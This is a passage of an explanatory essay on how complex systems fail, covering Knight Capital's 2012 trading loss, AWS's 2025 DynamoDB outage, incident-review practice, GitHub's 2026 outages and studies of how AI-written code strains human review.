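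Studying only flights that went wrong can also make an error seem more dangerous than it is. KUNC's *Air Safety on Autopilot* (2011) reported on a group that examined thousands of normal flights as well as hundreds with incidents and accidents. A majority of the accidents involved problems with manual flying, but auditors also saw manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. If that rate applied to the nearly 40 million flights that airlines now make each year, about 10 million would include such an error, and almost all of those would land safely. The errors may still raise the risk, but they are too common to explain by themselves why a particular flight crashed.

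The same question applies to Rayo and colleagues' eighteen cases. Automated systems may hide one another's faults on thousands of flights where a pilot notices in time or the fault clears. The Volpe Center, a U.S. government research centre, found in data from normal operations that pilots regularly face failures and malfunctions. Automation also prevents accidents, as when a computer stops a tired pilot from stalling the aircraft, but investigators have no reason to examine a flight that lands on time. To estimate how dangerous a silent fault is, a researcher could examine every flight in a fleet on which two sensors disagreed, whatever the outcome, and record how many crews noticed, how long they took, and how much height or speed they had left at that point.

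## Software services: Knight Capital in 2012 and Amazon's cloud in 2025

Software companies already keep the kind of records that such a study of flights would need. Their machines log what they do, and their engineers discuss faults in chat channels that save every message. Companies rarely publish this material, so outsiders mostly learn about failures that were too big to hide. Two of these have detailed public accounts, Knight Capital's runaway trading program in 2012 and a failure of Amazon's cloud service in 2025.

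### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its programs traded shares that no customer wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading.

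The program, called SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. It once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send child orders without stopping.

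In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the "flag" that had once activated it, a yes-or-no marker on an order. On any server that still had only the old code, a flagged order would activate Power Peg. Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

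The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when pre-market orders caused Knight's system to start sending staff automatic e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so the firm lost 89 minutes in which it could have fixed the fault at no cost.

At 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order and 1,500 per second. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

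Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building as the market opened. The New York Stock Exchange contacted the firm within minutes, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Advanced Trading's *Was Knight's Disaster Caused By Lack of an Off Switch?*. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion, together more than 3,000 times the limit. If the position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed the limit within the first second.

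Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limit, sound an alarm or block further orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

Engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a standard first response in software. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too. If SMARS spread its orders evenly, the share of new orders reaching the old code rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC's order doesn't state when the engineers removed the code, so nobody can work out from it how much of the loss came afterwards.

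### Why the trading went on

According to resilience engineers, Knight's engineers could not explain the fault, took time to bring in senior managers, and got permission to stop trading only when the firm was already ruined. The SEC does not describe this delay, but it found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Advanced Trading raised confusion over authority only as a question. The two accounts are compatible, since people without a rule for disconnecting would probably ask somebody, but the lack of a rule is much better supported by evidence than the delay.

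Stopping was also a sacrifice judgment. Knight was a market maker, a firm that commits to keep offering to buy and sell. Fortune (2012) reported that market makers must stay open unless there is a major error, while other high-speed traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble. Someone at Knight therefore had to decide that the error was major before anyone knew what it was.

Over the 45 minutes, the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, a halt at 9:35 would have limited it to about $50 million. At that speed, any response that waits for a diagnosis comes too late, and only a limit already built into the software can act in time. Elsewhere at Knight, some strategies in one of its trading groups had such limits and shut down automatically when their losses passed a threshold.

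Charette, in *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*, notes that the firm had no effective kill switch for the program that nearly put it out of business. Knight's chief executive still doubted the value of market-wide kill switches, because they could stop all of a firm's trading when only one area had a problem. His objection is fair for small faults, and it supports using switches that each stop a single program. A switch of that kind on SMARS would have been enough to stop the errant trading.

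### Amazon's outage of October 20, 2025

Amazon's engineers found the fault behind the 2025 outage in 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, databases and other services to organisations. The outage began in its Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls its most popular. The technical details below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

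AWS's customers and many of its own services use a database called DynamoDB. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back a numerical address. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS automated updates to the directory entry. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put those plans into the directory. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

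The failure needed an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor quickly applied one of the newest and began a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. The delayed Enactor now wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was out of date by the time it acted.
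5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was the one in use, and every address for DynamoDB disappeared from the directory.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying further plans, so people had to repair the system by hand. Engineers call this kind of fault a *race condition* because the result depends on which process finishes first. This fault could not have happened with a single Enactor and no clean-up. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the service robust against other failures, so the outage is an example of a system that is robust yet fragile.

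| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., October 19 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the directory entry as the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore it, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming requests and start restarting the system that manages AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system recovers, and a backlog of network settings begins to move |
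| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy machines |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new machines normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

Engineers had repaired the original fault after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Nearly twelve more hours of disruption followed.

### Why recovery took twelve more hours

EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has a management system that holds a "lease" on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

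When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that each attempt expired before the system could finish it, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. The system therefore couldn't work through the queue as it would an ordinary backlog, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

Suppose a system handles 100 requests a minute. Each request expires after ten minutes, and the sender then tries again, but the system spends as long on an expired request as on a live one. If 5,000 requests arrive at once, the system completes 1,000 in the first ten minutes. The other 4,000 then expire but stay in the queue, with 4,000 new copies behind them. Working through the expired requests takes 40 minutes, and by then the copies have expired too. The system stays busy but completes no more requests before they expire. The overloaded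 clerk in the earlier example always finishes some work, so the backlog there shrinks whenever fewer jobs arrive than the clerk can handle. Here, retries keep the backlog from shrinking even if no new requests arrive.

Engineers can restore the system by emptying the queue and letting requests in slowly. Admitting 1,000 every ten minutes would clear all 5,000 in 50 minutes. AWS's engineers did much the same at 4:14 a.m., when they limited new requests and restarted the management system's machines, which cleared their queues. They took nearly two hours to reach this step because no established procedure covered the situation and they were taking care not to make it worse.

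Clearing one queue moved the load to the next system. New virtual machines need network settings before they can communicate, and hours of delayed settings now arrived together. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, started using new machines before those machines had received their settings. An automatic health check took some of them out of service when they did not respond, then put them back when they passed the next check. This switching overloaded the health checks, which led the automation to remove more capacity. Engineers ended the cycle by turning off the automatic removal, much as the Lufthansa crew had turned off some of their air-data units.

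### Whose fault is it?

A customer whose service failed that night had several reasons to suspect its own systems, judging by the symptoms AWS lists, though AWS does not discuss this confusion. The customer's existing machines were running normally, and requests for new ones returned errors such as "request limit exceeded". That error usually means the customer has sent too many requests, but this time AWS was limiting everyone's requests.

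Customers also had trouble getting help from AWS. Some could not sign in, and for almost three hours customers could not open or read support cases. The support site had moved to another region, as planned, but a subsystem that holds account information returned invalid data, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if a request failed but, like Boeing with MCAS, had not provided for wrong data.

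Some of the affected customers did not use the Northern Virginia region. AWS's data-analysis service, Redshift, looked up certain users there whatever region they were in, so customers everywhere whose sign-in relied on this lookup could not run queries for about an hour and a half. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. A Signal user whose message did not send would have had no reason to suspect a database in Virginia.

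Woods calls the AWS outage a "wide swath" outage, in which a breakdown in one layer disables many seemingly unrelated organisations. He also calls it a benchmark failure and notes that Microsoft's cloud and the internet company Cloudflare had outages within about a month.

After the outage, engineers debated keeping systems in several regions and leaving the public cloud altogether, according to InfoQ. Customers who already had copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using them, although the copies were temporarily out of sync with the tables in Virginia. This protection requires customers to pay for a second copy and keep it consistent with the first. It may also become less effective if everyone adopts it, because customers who all move to the same neighbouring region could exhaust its capacity. The Taiwanese hospitals faced a similar problem when they all needed the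 same burn supplies.

### Faults that engineers caught

Big outages show what happens when the people running a service fall behind. To study how they keep up, Woods's group at Ohio State University formed a consortium with the online marketplace Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. They called it SNAFUcatchers, after "snafu", American soldiers' slang for a situation that is normal and a mess. The consortium's 2017 report, *Winter storm STELLA*, describes a workshop of about 20 people in New York that March. The report is named after the blizzard that stranded some of them there.

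Each company's team presented a fault it had chosen and already reviewed, and the other teams asked questions about it. Experts are usually better at solving problems than at describing how they solve them, so the researchers used real cases to draw out that expertise. The Ohio State group had spent weeks watching the companies at work beforehand.

In one case, an engineer setting up a single test server changed an installation recipe to fetch the newest version of Apache, the program that serves web pages. An automatic updater applied the new recipe to several hundred servers, where the new version failed to start. The update spread in stages, so the team watched the site lose servers while they worked out how many more it could spare. Some of the monitoring tools also ran on Apache, so the team could see less of what was happening. The site survived because the updater was broken on a few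 machines, which kept running the old version.

Another team found that even the simplest command on a server took minutes. The server recorded every command typed, partly so that engineers could review incidents later. A downstream program had stopped accepting these records, so each command had to wait until the attempt to record it timed out. The fault therefore delayed every step the engineers took to investigate it.

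The remaining team lost the service that hundreds of other teams used to build and test their software. It suspected a messaging system run by an outside company. That company had reported a capacity problem in the same data centre, but its display showed the messaging system as healthy and its staff said the fault was not theirs. The team moved to a fresh copy of the system anyway, and the trouble ended. It had to use a fallback it had prepared earlier, because it normally made such changes with the service that had failed. Eight years later, AWS's customers faced a similar puzzle on a far larger scale.

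SNAFUcatchers call such circular dependencies "strange loops", and these loops caused difficulty in all three cases. AWS too had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue its recovery.

### Woods' theorem and the costs of coordination

Engineers cannot see running software directly, so they infer what the machines are doing from what appears on their screens. *Woods' theorem* states that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's picture of it rapidly becomes less accurate. The decline might be rapid because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs that could interact, and a hundred form 4,950. An engineer who can keep track of 45 pairs can follow every pair in the smaller system but less than 1 percent of those in the larger one.

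It isn't a mathematical theorem, because nobody has defined the accuracy of a person's picture of the system or derived its decline. Designers also keep most components from interacting, so an engineer may need to know only a small fraction of those pairs. But the practical consequence doesn't depend on exactly how fast accuracy declines. Woods and Nolan (2021), in *You've Lost That Process Feeling*, point out that several people have to take turns being on call, and each has a different incomplete picture. They recommend that teams regularly share what they have learned from both small anomalies and major incidents.

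Combining several people's knowledge during an incident takes time and attention. Newcomers need a briefing, as Woods's account of lag would predict. Managers want to know when the service will return, and only the people trying to fix it can estimate that. In the workshop cases, colleagues stayed away from the responders' desks and did not interrupt them in chat. Some people gathered information to pass on, and some stood ready in case something else broke. One engineer, whose job was to shut down faulty processes by hand, wrote a small program to do it. Even that simple task required someone to define it, assign it and follow up.

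Teams can do part of this work in quiet periods, for example by keeping a list of whom to call. NASA's Mission Control uses "voice loops", permanent shared audio lines for each function, so that controllers can follow a problem by listening instead of asking for updates. But SNAFUcatchers warn that checklists that look clear in the office can mislead during a real event.

The workshop's evidence for this is thin. Three companies each picked one case, and all three responses worked. The same habits might be just as common in responses that failed, since Knight's engineers also searched, formed theories and tried a standard repair. SNAFUcatchers also claim that without engineers' continuous effort, many such systems would stop within days and all of them within a year. They offer no measurements to support this, although experience with neglected websites makes the direction plausible.

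### Breaking things on purpose

Some companies look for the limits of their systems by deliberately causing failures, a practice called *fault injection* or chaos engineering. The best-known example, Netflix's Chaos Monkey, switches off randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are at their desks. A service that depends on any single server soon fails, its owners fix it, and people get used to losing a few servers. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of a whole AWS region by sending its viewers' traffic elsewhere.

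On September 20, 2015, an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same AWS region put Netflix's rehearsals to a real test. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, the failure also affected other services in the region. Netflix's engineers reported only a brief disruption and credited their rehearsals. This is encouraging, but it is one company's account of its own success. Companies that can afford such exercises probably also have better engineers and more spare capacity, and there was no similar company without rehearsals to compare Netflix with.

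The method also finds only the faults that someone thinks of injecting. Switching off one of AWS's three Enactors would have shown that the other two carried on, but the failure involved an Enactor that kept running very slowly. To reproduce it, a tester would have had to add a long delay to one Enactor while newer plans were appearing and a clean-up was starting. A tester could have found the collapse of the server-management system more easily, by cutting the system off from DynamoDB for two hours and then reconnecting it. But the collapse depended on the number of servers, so a small test might have missed it.

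Exercises can themselves cause damage. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery with made-up data. One trading desk kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

### Review without blame

The other way to find limits early is to learn from past faults. In a *blameless review*, the people involved explain what they saw and why their actions made sense at the time, and the company agrees not to punish them. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment hide information, and that having the information is more useful than punishing them. Everyone at the workshop agreed that such reviews were essential and led to improvements, but these were people who run reviews, and SNAFUcatchers did not compare companies with and without them.

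They argue that most "blameless" companies still assign blame and withhold penalties only when the losses are small. After a costly failure, senior managers often take control and the review can become a staged event. Reviews usually cover technical details and leave out staffing, deadlines and management. Few people read old reviews, and one participant called the company's library of incidents a "write-only memory".

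After the failure, Knight's chief executive blamed "knuckleheads" in the technology department, as Charette reports, and the firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The web engineer John Allspaw argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the SEC's order cannot explain the accident, because the regulator's job was to list the rules Knight had broken. The order did not describe what the engineers were trying to do, which trade-offs they faced or what they did well. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates such questions in aviation, but electronic trading has no equivalent body. The Harvard Kennedy School Student Review proposed investigations of market failures that would carry no disciplinary consequences.

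With a separate investigator, a regulator could punish negligence without relying on the testimony that engineers need to learn from a failure. Giving up penalties altogether is harder to defend when a firm's mistakes hurt outsiders, as Knight's did. Its trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices.

### Surprises or ordinary errors?

SNAFUcatchers list Knight Capital first among ten failures caused by what they call "dark debt", meaning weaknesses in how distant parts of a system interact that nobody can recognise until a failure reveals them. Dark debt differs from technical debt, which consists of shortcuts that programmers knowingly take and can later tidy up. SNAFUcatchers argue that careful design, code review and testing are not enough to prevent such failures, because companies had already used these methods to build the systems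 that failed.

That reply does not work for Knight. The SEC found that the group responsible for SMARS had no written procedures for developing or deploying code, although other groups at Knight did. Nobody had retested Power Peg in 2005. The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the event. Comparing the files on the eight servers would have shown that one was different, without any insight into dark interactions.

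Allspaw objects that such "could have" statements describe a world that did not exist and do not explain why sensible people acted as they did. Skipped steps, like pilots' manual flying errors, are too common to explain an accident by themselves. He is right that these statements do not explain people's actions, but a check can be worth having even if nobody knows why it was missing. An automatic limit on the account would have been even better, because it would also have stopped a fault that no reviewer had noticed.

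The failure surprised Knight's engineers and overturned their beliefs that Power Peg was dead and that going back to the old version was safe. For the firm as a whole, though, a faulty trading program was a known hazard. The SEC had adopted its rule in 2010 to make brokers control such risks, and Knight had lost $7.5 million to bad automated quotes ten months earlier. In Alderson's terms, the firm's surprise was closer to situational than fundamental.

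The evidence from Amazon's case is more mixed. Checking a condition once and acting on it later is a familiar programming error, and the usual remedy is to check again at the moment of acting. The failure of 2015 had also already shown that other services in the region depended on DynamoDB. The events after the repair fit the theory better. Each system that recovered released a load that overwhelmed the next, and experienced engineers had no procedure for it. But network engineers have known since the 1980s that repeated attempts can overload a system, so the mechanism was new only in that place and at that scale.

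Known precautions could therefore have prevented both failures. This is consistent with Woods's claim that some event, whatever it is, will exceed a system's limits. But his theory does little to identify which precaution was missing, and a company with a limited budget would do well to start with the ordinary ones. The theory is more useful for judging repairs. After the loss of October 2011, Knight restricted the hours of the system that had failed, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. None of these changes protected Knight against an error in any other program. AWS promised to fix the race condition, but also to slow incoming work whenever a queue grows long and to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Those two limits would help regardless of what caused the next backlog.

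## AI-written code: more output, more load on platforms and reviewers

Amazon promised limits on incoming work after its outage. A few months later, traffic surged on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which had too few limits of that kind. A programmer on GitHub keeps a project in a *repository*, saves each batch of changes as a *commit*, and proposes finished changes in a *pull request*. Someone then reviews the pull request and *merges* it into the project. AI coding agents can write the changes and open the pull request themselves, so one person can now submit far more pull requests.

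### What failed at GitHub

GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, published two statements about its outages in the spring of 2026. In the second, *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub says that it began work in October 2025 on a tenfold increase in capacity, but by February had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. Fedorov says the main reason is a rapid change in how people build software, with the use of AI agents growing sharply since the second half of December 2025. His graphs show monthly peaks of 90 million merged pull requests, 1.4 billion commits and 20 million new repositories.

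A single pull request can involve a dozen of GitHub's internal systems, including file storage, search, permissions and notifications. When one slows down, repeated requests can overload others, as they did at Amazon.

The outage of February 9 started in the database that handles sign-in and user accounts. According to the first statement, *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, GitHub made the mistakes behind it days and weeks earlier. In early February, an unintended change in new versions of two popular apps made them read from GitHub's servers more than ten times as often. The extra load built up as people updated the apps. On Saturday, February 7, GitHub released a new AI model and, to get it to customers quickly, began refreshing its stored copies of user settings every 2 hours instead of every 12. Weekend traffic was low, and no alarm went off. On Monday, the usual traffic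 peak, many more app updates and another model release overwhelmed the database.

Engineers soon identified the refresh change but took much longer to find out why the apps' traffic kept rising. They also had no switch that could block only the harmful requests. The settings had grown from a few bytes per user to kilobytes, and nobody noticed the danger because the stored copies kept most of the load off the database.

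The two statements describe five major incidents:

| Date in 2026 | What failed | Immediate cause, by GitHub's account |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Machines that test and build customers' code | A gap in monitoring data led security rules to block storage in every region |
| February 9 | Sign-in and user accounts | Heavy traffic from two apps, plus more frequent refreshing |
| March 5 | Scheduling of tests and builds | A switch to a backup database left no copy that could accept new data |
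| April 23 | The queue that merges pull requests | A software error undid earlier changes; it affected 658 repositories |
| April 27 | Search | Overload, probably from an attack by a network of hijacked computers |

GitHub (2026) reports that the March incident affected 95 percent of the automated jobs that ran during it, and that a smaller failure on April 1 made every code search fail for more than two hours.

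Only two of the five major incidents were overloads, and GitHub did not trace either to AI agents. The other three were configuration or programming errors. In its first statement, GitHub nonetheless attributed the instability mainly to fast-growing load, close links between components, and a limited ability to turn away excess requests. Both accounts can be true, since a database near its limit has less spare capacity to absorb a faulty app or an attack. But GitHub did not publish how close its systems were to their limits or how much of the traffic came from agents. It was also moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud and rewriting parts of its software, and changes of that size can cause failures even when demand is steady.

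GitHub responded by redesigning how it stores user settings, separating critical services so they would not fail together, and adding computing capacity. It also promised to report small incidents as well as large ones, so customers would not have to guess whose fault a problem was, as Amazon's customers had to. GitHub (2026) reported six incidents in February, four in March, ten in April and nine in May. The changes had not stopped the incidents by May, though fuller reporting may account for some of the later ones.

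### Hochstein's reading

Lorin Hochstein, the software engineer who writes Surfing Complexity, interpreted the second statement using Woods's Messy 9. He treats the growth in agents' activity as a rise in tempo, which puts GitHub at risk of saturation. Lag arises because GitHub probably has to redesign parts of its system, not just add machines, and it runs too close to its limits until the redesign is done. Outages then take up the time of the engineers doing the redesign, which delays it and makes further outages more likely.

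Suppose a redesign needs 12 months of a team's full attention. If outages take up a quarter of the team's time, the redesign takes 16 months, and demand keeps growing during the extra four.

GitHub reported the growth and the bottlenecks, but the vicious circle is Hochstein's inference. He says he does not work at GitHub and does not know the details. Fedorov reports quick progress and does not mention outages delaying the redesign. One detail supports Hochstein's inference. Engineers had put riskier systems first and had not yet isolated the search system that failed on April 27, so their time was evidently scarce.

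Hochstein also doubts that AI will make services more reliable, because he thinks language models are more likely to add load than to relieve it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been available less than 99 percent of the time over the previous 60 days. GitHub's case supports the claim that AI adds load, but it doesn't rule out that AI could also help engineers redesign an overloaded system.

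In a later post, Surfing Complexity quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who kept a journal for a month and marked each day on which a GitHub outage had disrupted his work. Almost every day had a mark, and on the day he wrote about it, he had been unable to review pull requests for about two hours. He decided to move his project elsewhere. Git, the tool underneath GitHub, was designed to work without a central server, so this dependence on one company is a complexity penalty that came with GitHub's convenience.

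### Twice the load for each reviewer

Even when GitHub is working, people have to review the code that agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limits on AI use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the estimates are based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

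The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + β log(1 + Lᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + error,

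where yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests from developer i in month t. The term αᵢ captures the developer's usual level, and δₜ captures anything that affected everyone that month. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and L is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month. Starting to use AI added 0.11 to the logarithm, and experience with it added about 0.27 at the April 2026 level of use. Together they multiply output by e^0.38, or 1.46.

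The rest of the doubling came from changes shared across the company, some of which may also be due to AI. The 1.46 figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive developers build up AI-written lines faster. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not significant at the 5 percent level. But developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

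Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The number that got a written comment from a person rose by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

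This looks like saturation. In the earlier example, doubling the arrivals would overwhelm the clerk if the clerk was already busy more than half the time. Waiting times at the company rose too. Before the surge, 90 percent of the pull requests that got written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company let more of the work bypass careful human review, which kept the backlog from growing without limit.

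The records do not show whether reviewers were unable to read more closely or saw no need to. Some may have decided that a change already checked by an AI reviewer did not need their comments. The company also introduced automatic approval for some changes, a choice that could make sense even if reviewers had time to spare.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the early 2024 rate for those pull requests and to 36 percent for pull requests with signs of AI use. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code over the same period,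 so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over more lines. The drop does not prove that reviewers paid less attention, because AI also tends to write long-winded code, which may need fewer comments per line.

### Did quality fall?

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change stayed about level, declining slightly. It should have risen if reviewers at the company were letting more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after allowing for how often they do each. These results count against the simple claim that more AI-written code and less human review quickly lower quality.

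The evidence has gaps. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. The researchers describe this as essentially flat, but it means the share that failed rose from 9 to 15 percent. Even if the share of changes that are reversed stays stable, the total number of reversals rises as output grows. Developers can also patch a fault instead of reversing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but nobody knows how many of those fixes repaired old faults and how many new ones. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

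Woods's theory predicts that reviewers will run out of capacity, that people will adapt, and that the headline figure will not show what is lost when they do. All three predictions fit this company, whose target counted merged pull requests but did not track who had read them. The risk, under this theory, is an unusual failure that requires somebody to understand code nobody has read, which a count of reversals would not detect. The theory does not predict that every change will contain more errors.

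No evidence could disprove the theory as stated so far. Researchers could test it by comparing outages of similar severity in code that a person had reviewed closely and in code that only AI had reviewed. If the theory is right, outages in the code reviewed only by AI should take longer to resolve.

### From more code to more releases

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI changed output at successive steps for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work unattended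 brought it to 180 percent. Releases, the numbered versions published for others to use, rose by only 30 percent.

| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production model in which code and human effort substitute poorly for each other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, of 0.25. A simple version of such a model, with equal weights chosen for convenience, is

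Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3),

where Y is output, X is code and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

Much of the drop comes after pull requests, from 2.5 to 1.3, so the pattern does not place the bottleneck at review. A team that releases monthly may put more changes into each version, in which case the number of releases understates what users get. Usage data suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The number of new apps grew to varying degrees in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have not yet found them. The study also relies mostly on public code and covers little of the software that companies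 write for their own use.

In many public projects, review by another person cannot be the bottleneck because it seldom happens. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined a sample of 2,019 merged pull requests by developers using Anthropic's Claude models. The developers had merged 95 percent of these themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. The median pull request was merged within half an hour.

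Hua's main study used a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when a US export directive forced its users onto weaker models. Having Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). In a separate comparison, developers who upgraded to a newer model merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, but this difference was not significant either. Merge rates were already above 90 percent and had little room to rise, so they are a poor measure of whether the stronger models wrote better code. People who merge their own work may be limited by their own attention, or by how many changes they think are worth making.

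### Can AI reviewers clear the queue?

One response to a shortage of human reviewers is to have AI review the code, and AI reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a test built from 1,800 past pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. An AI reviewer read each change without being told that it contained a bug and ranked its comments by severity. The bug counted as found if it was among the top five comments. On the 1,000 public pull requests, the best model in February 2026 found 47.7 percent of the bugs, and the best in July found 71.9 percent.

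The July model found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those discovered only after merging. The second figure is the stronger argument for AI review because those bugs had got past whatever checks people made, so an AI reviewer working alongside a person could catch many faults that the person misses.

Replacing the human reviewer is harder to justify. The AI reviewers' scores fell by as much as 25.5 percent on the 800 pull requests from a company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowing the rest of the project. They also did worse on large changes that mix several kinds of work, and some trusted misleading descriptions of what a change did. If AI wrote both the code and the description, an AI reviewer may make the same mistaken assumption, much as the Lufthansa jet's two frozen sensors agreed with each other.

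The test counts the bugs found, but not the time people spend on unhelpful comments. At five comments per review, the best model produces about seven comments for each known bug it finds. Some of the other comments may point to real faults, but most everyday pull requests probably contain no serious bug, so the ratio in practice could be worse. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but found no additional serious ones and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many of the AI's comments but took longer on average to close pull requests. Both studies predate the newest models, which may do better.

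At the company in He's study, overall waiting times fell because fewer pull requests went to careful human review, which stayed slow. AI review can therefore remove the delay without giving anyone more time to understand the code.

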